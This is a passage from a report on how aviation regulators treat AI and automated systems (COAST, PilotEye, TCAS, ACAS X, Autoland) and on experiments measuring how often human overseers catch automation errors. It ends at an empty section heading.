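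Courts can also refuse to count nominal human review as real review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The test is how much the score influences the decision, rather than who formally makes it. The ruling includes no guidance on how a lender can check a score well.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He argues for keeping human oversight, with institutions that guard against both problems by having others check the overseers.

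Green's evidence also applies more strongly to some jobs than to others. A judge may never learn whether a defendant would have reoffended, and so has little chance to learn which scores to distrust. Air traffic controllers see within minutes whether two aircraft stayed apart, and they can practise in simulators with planted errors. They may therefore get better at judging a tool, although a tool that rarely fails will give them little practice in ordinary work.

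Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to support any planned human oversight with empirical evidence, and to submit both to public review before adoption. He doesn't propose letting algorithms run without people. For an air traffic tool, his requirements would mean measuring how often controllers catch its errors before approving it, and not counting the controller as a safeguard if the provider couldn't show that the check worked.

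### What each regime asks of the human check

The rules differ in how far they relax their requirements when a human checks the AI, and in what the maker or user must show about that person.

| Rule | What the human check changes | What the rule asks about the person |
|---|---|---|
| US exclusion for decision support | Removes FDA's device review | Access to the reasons, and enough time to review them |
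| ISO 26262 | Lowers the integrity level | The share of people who could avert harm, from tests or judgement |
| UN rules for driver assistance | Allows the system to leave part of the driving to the driver | Continuous monitoring of the driver's engagement |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Removes the high-risk requirements | The provider's account of the tool's limited role, and human review in some cases |
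| AI Act, Article 14 | Lowers no other requirement | Means to understand and override the system, plus trained overseers with authority |

A controller assessing a proposed turn would need everything in the right-hand column, and might still accept a plausible mistake.

ISO 26262 comes closest to measuring how often people catch a system's errors, but its tests suit failures that drivers can feel, such as a sudden pull on the steering wheel. A bad recommendation gives no such signal, so a provider could use the 20-driver test for an advisory tool only by planting errors among the tool's recommendations.

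## Approval records for advisory and automatic systems

Approval records don't show a simple advantage for systems that only advise. Garmin's Autoland, which can land a light aircraft with nobody at the controls, received its first approval in 2020. PilotEye, a camera system that only points out other aircraft to the pilot, apparently still had no certificate in late 2026, five years after one of its makers applied for one. But PilotEye depends on machine learning and Autoland doesn't, so we can learn little from comparing them about how a system's authority to act, by itself, affects approval.

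### COAST and the gap between landing aircraft

Every aircraft leaves a turbulent wake, so controllers keep landing aircraft a minimum distance apart. Cappellazzo's *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions* describes a European scheme in which an Airbus A320 stays 4 nautical miles behind a Boeing 747. At a ground speed of 140 knots, the A320 covers that distance in 103 seconds. A 30-knot headwind increases this to 131 seconds, so the runway handles fewer landings. Time-based separation keeps the gap at 103 seconds by shortening the distance to about 3.1 nautical miles. Cutting the average gap from 100 to 90 seconds, for example, raises the landing rate from 36 to 40 an hour.

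EUROCONTROL's Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool (COAST) uses machine learning to calculate the spacing between aircraft on approach more precisely. EASA applied its draft guidance to COAST as a worked example in its 2024 concept paper. This was not an approval, but it shows what evidence the agency expects.

On the display, the controller sees two markers behind each landing aircraft. The final target distance (FTD) shows how far back the next aircraft must be when the leader reaches the runway. The initial target distance (ITD) is the gap to set up earlier, before the leader slows down. If the leader slows from 160 to 135 knots while the follower continues at 160, the gap shrinks by about 0.4 nautical miles a minute, and the ITD allows for this.

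In the example, the FTD is at Level 1A because it replaces a table of distances that controllers already used. The ITD is at Level 1B because it is new, and controllers are neither used to working it out themselves nor trained to do so. They "must rely" on the tool for it, though they may leave a larger or smaller gap as long as they respect the FTD. The whole system takes the higher level, 1B.

Both parts have the same proposed assurance level, SWAL 3, which comes from a generic safety assessment by EUROCONTROL. The air traffic provider, the software integrator and the local authority would have to confirm it. SWAL 3 is also the strictest level at which EASA initially allows machine learning in air traffic software, so a stricter local result would rule out the learned models.

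The generic assessment identifies three hazards: a wake encounter, a collision on the runway and a collision in the air. Nearly all of its nine criteria require the risk per approach to be no greater than under the old distances, rather than below a fixed collision rate.

### The statistical limits and the fallback

To apply that standard to the FTD, analysts look at the time gaps between aircraft spaced at the old minimum distance in light wind. These gaps vary because pilots and aircraft types slow down differently. For each aircraft type, analysts record three reference values: the median, the value that 10% of gaps fall below, and the value that 1% fall below. For aircraft spaced exactly at the FTD, in any wind, no more than 50%, 10% and 1% of gaps may fall below these values, respectively.

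The 1% limit allows the same share of short gaps as the old rules did in light wind, and most short gaps do no harm. A more serious weakness is that the limits don't control how short the shortest gaps are. A tool could meet the 1% limit whether those pairs fell one second or twenty seconds below the lowest reference value.

Other requirements partly cover this. Developers must compare the results with a physics-based model and investigate the cases where the two differ most. The displayed distance also can't fall below the minimum radar separation, however wrong the model is.

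EUROCONTROL didn't have enough data to prove the learned models safe for every combination of inputs. COAST therefore includes "coverage functions", which determine where it may use the models. Analysts divide a separate set of flights by features such as wind, runway, aircraft type and airline, then check each group against the three limits. A group passes only if its measured error rate and the upper end of the confidence interval are both low enough, with a small tolerance for each. For groups that fail, the tool calculates the distance with a conservative model that doesn't use machine learning.

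An airline would need about 300 approaches, with none below the lowest reference value, to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such low approaches is under 1%. If five were below it, the airline would need about 1,050 approaches, which would take nearly a year and a half at two suitable approaches a day. When many groups are tested, some can also pass by luck. If 60 groups all had a true rate just above 1%, about three would pass at that confidence level.

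These checks have to use local data. EUROCONTROL builds each airport's models from that airport's own weather and flight records, and in 2024 it listed this retraining as a constraint. Cappellazzo names Heathrow, Amsterdam and Gatwick as users of time-based separation, but names no airport that uses the machine-learning version.

### What the controller can check on final approach

Suppose the right distance behind the 747 is 3.1 nautical miles and the tool shows 2.7. The A320 would follow 88 seconds behind instead of 103. If the minimum radar separation at that airport is 2.5 nautical miles, that limit doesn't prevent the error, because 2.7 is above it. A marker at 2.7 looks as reasonable to the controller as one at 3.1, because the controller can't see the wake or recalculate how long this crew will take to fly the last few miles in this wind.

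The controller can check other things, such as whether the tool has the aircraft in the right order and whether a marker has jumped. Cappellazzo lists several automatic warnings, including one for an aircraft out of sequence and one for a follower catching up too quickly. The sequence warning can expose a wrong input. A catch-up warning based on the FTD mainly checks the aircraft against the tool's own figure, so it will come too late if that figure is too small.

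The controller therefore probably catches almost none of the small errors in the FTD, despite having full authority over the spacing. The evidence in EASA's example concerns the model, the lower limit on distance and the conservative fallback, and doesn't rely on a stated catch rate. An assessor would want roughly the same evidence if the tool set the spacing itself. The controller's authority doesn't justify SWAL 3, but that level may still be reasonable because many short gaps cause no dangerous wake encounter.

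The controller's role is clearer when the tool fails visibly in a strong headwind. Aircraft may then be 3.1 nautical miles apart although the old rule requires 4, and the controller has to widen the gaps or send some aircraft around for another approach.

### PilotEye's long certification

In clear weather, pilots of small aircraft avoid each other mainly by looking out of the window. The Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne developed PilotEye to help them. Its neural network searches camera images for other aircraft, including gliders and drones that don't transmit their position. PilotEye shows any it finds on the traffic display, and the pilot decides what to do.

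Daedalean and EASA worked on the method of approval before anyone applied for a certificate. In May 2021 they finished a ten-month project that used visual traffic detection as its test case, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). Aviation engineers usually picture development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. A joint project in 2020 extended the V to a W. The added middle covers preparing the data, training the model and verifying it, before engineers put the model into the aircraft's computer and test it again. The 2021 project finished examining the steps of the W. Its public report also includes a hazard assessment for traffic detection and discusses how to recognise unfamiliar inputs in flight.

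EASA used findings from both projects in its first guidance on machine learning. Daedalean therefore helped develop the method regulators would use to judge its own product. That was probably unavoidable for a new technology, but it makes the FAA's separate review more valuable.

According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, and EASA reviewed the project at the same time. A supplemental type certificate approves a change to an existing aircraft design. Daedalean dates the two regulators' project-specific requirements to April 2022. EASA's general special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, became final on 19 April 2022.

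The expected date of approval then slipped repeatedly. At one point Avidyne hoped for a certificate within the year, but told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put this at risk. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. By June 2025 the expected date was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025), a promotional article that also reported that the system had passed two of four audits. Such audits normally cover planning, development, verification and a final review. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that the third audit would begin in summer 2025 and that the drone maker Destinus was taking over Daedalean.

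There is no public sign that a certificate followed. In September 2026, EASA gave other authorities a summary of its AI work that listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no certified system. That month, Ryan described cockpit AI as something developers were demonstrating at a conference. One of the exhibits, FOR-DEC AI, helps crews compare options, and its maker stressed that the pilot would still decide.

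Another candidate for the first approval was software that warns pilots when they are about to run off the end of a runway. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve AI in such a system before traffic detection. EASA approved a runway overrun system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions "predictive algorithms", and Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) calls the system "energy-based". Both descriptions fit a conventional physics calculation, so the approval isn't evidence that EASA has certified machine learning.

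### What PilotEye has to prove

The makers are seeking approval at DAL C, the usual level for software whose failure would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, but probably not cause a crash. DAL C and COAST's SWAL 3 are each the highest level EASA initially allows for machine learning.

Daedalean's chief executive explained in Scerri (2025), *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company trains its network on one set of flight data, verifies it on another and locks it before installation. The same image then always produces the same result, and any update has to pass new tests. But a locked network can still miss a glider against a cloud, and it will repeat that error whenever it receives the same image.

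Flight tests can supply only part of the evidence. Daedalean has flown the helicopter version for more than 1,200 hours. Even if it had never failed in that time, the rule of three would support only the claim that it fails no more than about once every 400 hours. Recorded images are more useful because engineers can test thousands of encounters without flying each one again, provided the recordings include the kinds of aircraft and weather that cause trouble.

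The pilot can check some of the output by looking where the display shows an aircraft, and a false detection usually wastes only a few seconds. But Daedalean says the network can recognise an object from a few pixels, before a person could see it, so a pilot who looks and sees nothing can't tell an early warning from a false one. As with a conflict alert, a missed aircraft does no harm as long as the pilot still looks as often as before.

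### TCAS, an adviser that pilots must obey

TCAS II, the version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System used on airliners, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. Its basic calculation divides distance by closing speed, so two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots are 30 seconds from their closest point. TCAS first shows the crew the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

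TCAS does not control the aircraft, but international rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots aren't supposed to decide for themselves whether to climb or descend, because there isn't time and a pilot who picks the other direction may fly into the aircraft the advisory was meant to avoid.

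Developers validated the logic with large numbers of simulated encounters based on radar recordings, as well as trials on airliners. In these simulations a standard pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then pulls up or pushes down at a quarter of the force of gravity. The international standard limits the share of collisions that may remain with TCAS, compared with the number expected without it:

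| The other aircraft | Collisions remaining |
|---|---|
| Has no collision avoidance system | 18% |
| Has one, and its pilot responds | 4% |
| Has one, but its pilot doesn't respond | 32% |

The third figure is probably higher than the first because the two units coordinate. Once they have agreed that one aircraft will climb and the other descend, the agreement limits what the first aircraft can do if the second aircraft's crew carries on as before.

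The standard therefore measures how many collisions TCAS prevents, assuming the pilot follows its advice. This reverses the usual argument for advisory systems, which is that a human can catch their errors. TCAS needs the pilot's response to prevent a collision, but the pilot's presence doesn't loosen the standard for wrong advice. Pilots don't always respond as the simulations assume, and a later section gives the recorded rates.

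Manufacturers develop TCAS II software to design assurance level (DAL) B, one level stricter than PilotEye's DAL C. A false traffic symbol from PilotEye makes a pilot look out of the window, but a false order to descend from TCAS II could cause a collision within seconds.

TCAS took many years to approve and install. The FAA chose the design in 1981, Congress required it on larger airliners in 1987, and US airlines had until the end of 1993 to fit it. Corrections were also slow. A standard for version 7.1, which dealt with the two problems described in EUROCONTROL's collision risk study, appeared in 2008, and European operators had until December 2015 to install that version on existing aircraft.

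### ACAS X and the calculated table

The FAA began funding research on ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, in 2008. TCAS depends on a large set of rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand. For ACAS X, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory instead wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move over the next half minute and assigned a penalty to each bad result. The penalty is large for a near collision, small for an unnecessary alert, and in between for reversing an earlier instruction.

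A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each combination of altitudes, climb rates and time remaining, it calculates which advisory has the lowest expected penalty, allowing for advisories the system could still give later. It stores the results in a large table. In flight, the system estimates where the aircraft are, allows for uncertainty in the measurements and looks up the best advisory. The pilot's job is the same as with TCAS.

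Because a computer produces the table, engineers can change a penalty and recalculate the table instead of rewriting rules. But a table that is optimal for the model may be wrong for real aircraft if the model is poor. Developers therefore tested ACAS X in simulated encounters, on recorded traffic, and in flight, and compared it with TCAS. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved mathematically which advisories are safe under stated assumptions about how aircraft move, and compared these with the table's advisories. They found situations where the table's advisory didn't meet their definition of safe, though developers could accept some of these if the encounters were very unlikely.

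American and European standards bodies published the standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018, ten years after the research began. Some of the work went into new sources of surveillance data and versions for other types of aircraft, but a large part went into producing the evidence needed to replace TCAS, which already prevented most collisions. Machine learning doesn't explain the long development, because ACAS X isn't trained on examples. Every entry in its table follows from a model and penalties that people wrote down. A change in authority doesn't explain it either, since pilots already had to obey TCAS.

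A related version for drones allows a direct comparison between a lookup table and neural networks. The table took up about two gigabytes, and researchers trained networks that approximated it in roughly a thousandth of the space. Engineers can look up any entry in the table, but they need special mathematical tools to prove what a network will do between tested points. The networks advise the same manoeuvres with the same authority, and engineers need most of the additional proof because the advice now comes from a trained model.

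### When the autopilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre

On most airliners, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies a TCAS advisory by hand. Airbus developed a function that lets the autopilot fly it. EASA approved the function for the A380 in August 2009, and Airbus later offered it on other models. The crew can disconnect the autopilot at any time. If the autopilot is already off, the display shows the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre.

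Comparing TCAS advisories flown by a pilot with those flown by the autopilot is the closest thing in aviation to a controlled test of authority, because the advisory, the danger and the available time are the same and only the means of carrying out the manoeuvre differs. Airbus had to show that the autopilot would follow the advice accurately and without excessive force, and that a fault in the connection wouldn't make the aircraft climb or descend without an advisory. It didn't have to prove again that the advice itself was right.

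The function also makes part of the older evidence more reliable, because giving the system more authority brings the aircraft's behaviour closer to what the developers tested. In the TCAS simulations, the pilot reacts within five seconds and pulls with the right force. Real pilots can be late, overreact or go the wrong way, whereas an autopilot can fly the simulated manoeuvre nearly every time.

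Letting the autopilot fly TCAS advisories does remove one protection. A pilot flying by hand might refuse an advisory that was plainly wrong, for example because the other aircraft was in sight and already passing, but with the autopilot connected the pilot has to intervene to stop the manoeuvre. The rules already discouraged pilots from second-guessing TCAS, so there was little human checking for assessors to discount. Automatic execution could remove much more checking from a tool that proposed turns ten minutes ahead, because a controller would have time to look for other traffic.

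### Garmin Autoland

Many light aircraft carry a single pilot. If that pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button to start Autoland. The system can also start by itself if it detects that the pilot has stopped responding. It chooses an airport, taking into account weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. It announces the emergency by radio in a synthetic voice, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. The passengers don't have to approve any of these decisions. The software follows programmed rules and has no trained model.

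The FAA first approved Autoland in May 2020, for the Piper M600. Each further aircraft type needs its own approval because handling, brakes and engine controls differ. EASA and the FAA certified Autoland for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO in September 2026 (AirPro News, *EASA and FAA Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO*, 2026). The FAA approved it for the Epic E1000 AX on 30 September (Comoglio, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*, 2026). Owners of E1000 AX aircraft already delivered could then activate it.

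Automatic landing in ordinary service has to meet much stricter limits than emergency Autoland. Under European standards for airliners that land in fog, no more than one landing in a million, on average, may touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway. An airliner crew can divert to a clear airport instead, but when Autoland takes over from an unconscious pilot, the passengers' only alternative may be to try to land the aircraft themselves.

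As an invented example, suppose a lone pilot collapses once in a million flight hours and, without an automatic system to land the plane, everyone on board dies. A system that crashed on 1 emergency landing in 20 would reduce these accidents from 1,000 to 50 per billion flight hours. If pilots used the same system for every landing on one-hour flights, it would crash about once every 20 hours. Any regulator would try to improve a 1 in 20 failure rate, but even at that rate the system would save most of the people in the emergencies.

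The pilot is a good check against false activation, which is a separate hazard. Suppose the system starts unnecessarily once in 100,000 hours, a healthy pilot fails to cancel it 1 time in 100, and the landing fails 1 time in 20. This adds only 5 accidents per billion hours. A 99% catch rate is believable here because a healthy pilot knows immediately that he or she hasn't collapsed, and can take over with one button. A controller assessing a proposed turn can't be as sure whether the system is wrong.

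Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency in December 2025, more than five years after its first approval. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland started automatically. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they chose to let it continue, and it landed the plane near Denver. Regulators couldn't wait for evidence from real emergencies, so they had to approve Autoland based on analysis, simulation and test flights in which healthy pilots were ready to take over.

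### Authority, severity, machine learning and the alternative

| System | What the person does | Trained model | Alternative | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAST | Sets the spacing using the tool's markers | Yes | Older distance rules | Worked example in 2024, with local approval still needed |
| PilotEye | Looks, then decides whether to turn | Yes | Looking outside without help | Application in 2021, no known certificate by late 2026 |
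| TCAS II | Follows the advisory at once | No | Controllers and pilots' eyesight | Design chosen in 1981, US airliners equipped by end of 1993 |
| Airbus autopilot with TCAS | Monitors, and can disconnect | No | Flying the same advisory by hand | Approved for the A380 in 2009 |
| Autoland | Nothing, if unconscious | No | Often no qualified pilot | First approved in 2020 |

Among these systems, machine learning seems to delay approval more than authority to act without a human does. COAST is the best evidence, because its function already exists without machine learning. Heathrow has used time-based separation since 2015. The learned version mainly makes the separation distances more exact, and this requires much more evidence for each airport. The modest benefit may also explain some of the delay, since airports have less reason to pay for an improvement than for the original tool.

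PilotEye's five years are harder to interpret. Two regulators were working out a new method with a small company that then changed owners, and later applicants shouldn't have to repeat all of that work. Some of the time may also reflect funding or engineering delays that had little to do with the regulators.

Severity has a clearer effect on the assurance level. PilotEye and TCAS both leave the flying to the pilot, but a wrong TCAS instruction can be far more dangerous, and TCAS has the more demanding assurance level. Part of that severity comes from the rule that pilots must follow TCAS instructions. If pilots weighed those instructions against other information, wrong ones would do less harm, but correct ones would prevent fewer collisions.

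No public record shows an application for approval of a trained model with authority to keep airliners apart by itself, which is the most important case for air traffic control. EASA's limits on machine learning discourage companies from applying. ARGOS could provide a better comparison if an authority assessed the same software both for advising controllers and for acting alone. The difference in required evidence would show how much the authority relied on the controller to catch errors.

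## Experiments on whether people catch a tool's errors

Psychologists have measured how often people correct a tool's mistakes, which safety assessors usually have to estimate. They typically give people a tool that works well most of the time, plant an error and check whether people catch it. In most of the experiments below, participants missed at least a quarter of the planted errors. In several, they did worse on those cases than they would have without the tool, although many of the same tools improved performance on average.

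### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the main hypothesis in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even motivated people can't do it well for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skills they no longer use, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

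If Bainbridge is right, people catch a smaller share of a tool's errors as the tool improves. A catch rate measured with an early, error-prone version would then be too high for the version that goes into service. She argues that people lose both attention, which can happen within an hour, and skill, which takes months or years. Laboratory experiments mostly test the loss of attention.

### Conflicts that the aid fails to show

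Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in simulated traffic where pilots shared responsibility for decisions. A reliable conflict-detection aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

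*Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management* (Ericka Rovira and Raja Parasuraman, 2010) reported a larger drop in performance. Twelve fully qualified controllers worked through four 30-minute scenarios in which some aircraft manoeuvred freely and the controllers separated the rest. A reliable conflict probe helped them detect conflicts faster and more accurately than they did without it. When the probe was unreliable, they detected only 25% of conflicts if the probe tended to miss conflicts and 50% if it tended to give false alarms. With so few controllers, this gap may be partly due to chance. An earlier conference paper on the same kind of traffic, *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), reported only a marginal trend towards worse performance with the miss-prone aid.

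These results seem to conflict with an FAA meta-analysis that includes the 2010 experiment. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies of people working with and without imperfect aids. It lists Rovira and Parasuraman's two aids as 67% and 75% reliable. Overall performance was about the same with the 67% reliable aid as without an aid, and better with the 75% reliable one.

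Both findings can be true of the same controllers. Suppose there are three conflicts and the aid shows two of them. A controller who detects both of those, and finds the third 25% of the time, detects 75% of conflicts on average. A controller without the aid who finds each conflict 75% of the time has the same average, but is three times as likely to find the one the aid would have missed.

Rein and colleagues estimated that an aid begins to help when its reliability reaches 65%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and only two of the 12 studies, both from one research group, found any harm from an aid. The FAA's conflict probe was well above the threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft that it had correctly ignored, and below it if they counted none. Even an exact threshold would describe average performance, so an assessor couldn't use it to work out how many of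 the aid's errors controllers catch.

### Does more automation make failures harder to catch?

Many researchers expect people to recover less well from a system's failure when the system does more of the task. General Aviation News (2009) describes an experiment in which Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the system failed, those who had used more automation were worse at detecting collisions.

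More recent experiments at the University of Western Australia complicate this. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 participants one of several systems, each of which failed only once. One system highlighted conflicts and near-misses and left the participant to resolve the conflicts. Another resolved conflicts automatically. The share of participants who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with highlighting than with automatic resolution.

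Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. If so, a display that only directs attention, and leaves the person with full authority, can weaken the human check more than a system that acts alone does. If the highlighting used machine learning, EASA's scheme would place it at the lowest AI level that has any direct link to the user.

Some participants had both the automatic resolver and a display. When only the resolver failed, they noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the resolver alone, and the share who missed the failure was 8 percentage points lower. When both systems failed on the same conflict, the share who missed the failure was 15 percentage points higher than with the resolver alone. An independent display can therefore help a person supervise an autonomous controller, but a display that fails on the same conflicts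 is worse than having none.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, ran a similar comparison with 204 students. Each student faced 30 conflicts, and the automation failed on six. The groups did not differ significantly in how many failures they caught, but those supervising automatic resolution took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it had missed. The two airliners on crossing tracks from the start of this account would come more than 2 nautical miles closer together in that time.

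The number of failures may explain why the two experiments had different results. A student who has already seen the highlighting miss a conflict has a reason to check the other aircraft, whereas Bowden's participants had seen no earlier failure. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is right, the experiment with a single failure better indicates how well people would catch the errors of a tool that seldom fails in service.

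Griffiths and colleagues also found that the catch rate varied with the student's condition. Every three minutes, students rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the system from 1 to 10. A one-point rise in a student's workload, relative to their own average, reduced the odds of catching a failure by a factor of 1.75. Someone who would otherwise catch 80% of failures would then catch about 70%. Fatigue also made catches less likely, while higher trust made them slightly more likely, perhaps because students trusted the system more once they could predict its errors. An earlier study by the same group found different patterns for fatigue and trust, so assessors shouldn't rely much on the individual effects. But a single catch rate is probably too simple to describe a whole shift.

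### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias covers both overlooking a problem because no alert appeared (an omission error) and accepting wrong advice (a commission error). A person who makes a commission error is looking at the right aircraft but makes the wrong decision because of the advice.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. All the students had instruments that always showed the true situation, and they knew this. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time. Rein and colleagues later estimated the aid's effect on overall performance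 at zero.

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues studied wrong advice about aircraft conflicts in much more detail in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021). Each of 24 participants, mostly students, judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft over two days. Each pair appeared on crossing tracks, and the participant had eight seconds to decide whether the aircraft would come too close. In half the trials, a label beside each aircraft showed an automated aid's answer. The aid was wrong one time in ten, equally often for conflicts and for safe pairs.

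| Situation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No advice | 89% |
| Correct advice | 94% |
| Wrong advice | 73% |

Overall, participants with the aid were right about 92% of the time, slightly more often than participants alone (89%) or the aid alone (90%). But when the aid was wrong, they were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 11% on matching cases without advice. An assessor who used the 11% figure in the formula for the tolerable error rate would let the tool err nine times as often as it could with no human check, but the 27% figure justifies less than four times as often.

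The participants had good reasons to resist wrong advice. The researchers told them that the aid was imperfect, showed them their mistakes, and docked their bonus nine times as much for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting correct advice. Participants also seem to have kept looking at the traffic, since those who answered correctly despite wrong advice took about 2.5 seconds, half a second longer than without advice.

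To explain this, Strickland and colleagues modelled each decision as a race between two running totals of evidence, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". The first total to reach a threshold determines the answer. In the model that fitted the data, advice mainly slowed the total for the opposite answer and added little to the total for the answer it recommended. A person therefore still needs some information from the display to decide. But wrong advice slows the total for the correct answer, so the total for the wrong answer reaches the threshold first more often.

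People who gained more from correct advice also tended to lose more from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79. A provider that chose or trained controllers to get the most out of a tool might therefore end up with the controllers least likely to catch its errors.

Advice on how to resolve a conflict between aircraft can be harder to check than advice on whether there is one. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, 24 participants used a tool that detected conflicts and proposed solutions. Some of the flawed proposals resolved the first conflict but created a second one later. The advice still improved performance and reduced workload. These benefits are a good reason to introduce such tools, but an assessor can't infer from them how many of the secondary conflicts people noticed before accepting a proposal.

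### Whether better tools get less checking

Testing Bainbridge's hypothesis requires comparing more and less reliable tools. In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to fly a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and monitor an automatic system that was supposed to correct engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants detected 33% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they detected 82%. This difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task.

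This suggests that people become less watchful when a system behaves consistently and they have other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, also links complacency to manual tasks competing for the operator's attention. Air traffic controllers almost always have other tasks. The review found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it.

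A direct test of reliability gave weaker support. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A tool that was either 65% or 90% reliable recommended one of the vehicles. Among people who received detailed explanations, those with the less reliable tool rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 65% for those with the more reliable tool. Among people who received less detailed explanations, reliability made no significant difference.

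A more accurate tool can be safer even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one tool gives wrong advice 35 times in 100 and another 10 times in 100, and people catch 76% of the first tool's errors and 65% of the second's. About eight errors per 100 pieces of advice get through with the first tool and about four with the second. Uncaught errors are only about 58% lower with the second tool, although it makes 71% fewer errors.

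The reduction would be zero if the miss rate rose in exact proportion to the tool's improvement. None of these experiments found an effect that strong. But their results are a reason for assessors to measure the catch rate again after a major software update, even one that only improves the tool.

### Explanations and familiar advice

Explaining a recommendation might help people recognise when it is wrong, and both FDA and EASA expect makers of advisory systems to provide explanations. Gegoff and colleagues compared two levels of explanation. The less detailed display showed how the tool scored each vehicle. The more detailed one also showed which hazards the tool had included and how much each had changed the score, so participants could see when it had left a hazard out.

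With the extra detail, people correctly accepted good advice, and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate, in 94% of cases instead of 88%. They also reached correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18. But when the tool was 90% reliable, they rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the detailed explanation and 67% without it. The results don't show whether participants failed to examine the explanation closely or looked at it and missed the error.

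Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, along with AI predictions of the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model improved their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction. A deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients, reduced accuracy by 11.3 points. With highlighting, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement, even though the highlighted areas sometimes had nothing to do with the disease.

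Another approach is to make advice resemble the controller's own solutions. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) examined whether controllers reject a system's advice because it solves problems differently than they do. The work was part of MUFASA, a European project in which researchers showed controllers their own earlier solutions disguised as a computer's. Controllers accepted these more often than solutions from colleagues who worked differently, but still rejected about a quarter of them.

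A later European project, MAHALO, produced such advice with machine learning models trained on controllers' solutions to conflicts. Its researchers compared advice based on each controller's own style with advice based on a group's style or on a calculated optimum. They also varied how much explanation the display gave. In simulations with working controllers, neither personalisation nor extra explanation had a strong or consistent effect on their responses.

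MUFASA and MAHALO were mainly about getting controllers to accept good advice. A higher acceptance rate is useful if a tool is nearly always right, but it can also mean controllers accept more of the wrong advice. A model trained to imitate one controller is especially likely to reproduce that person's habitual mistakes, which the same controller may be the least able to notice. An evaluation of personalised advice therefore needs to include planted errors as well as measure acceptance rates.

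### Clinicians and wrong suggestions

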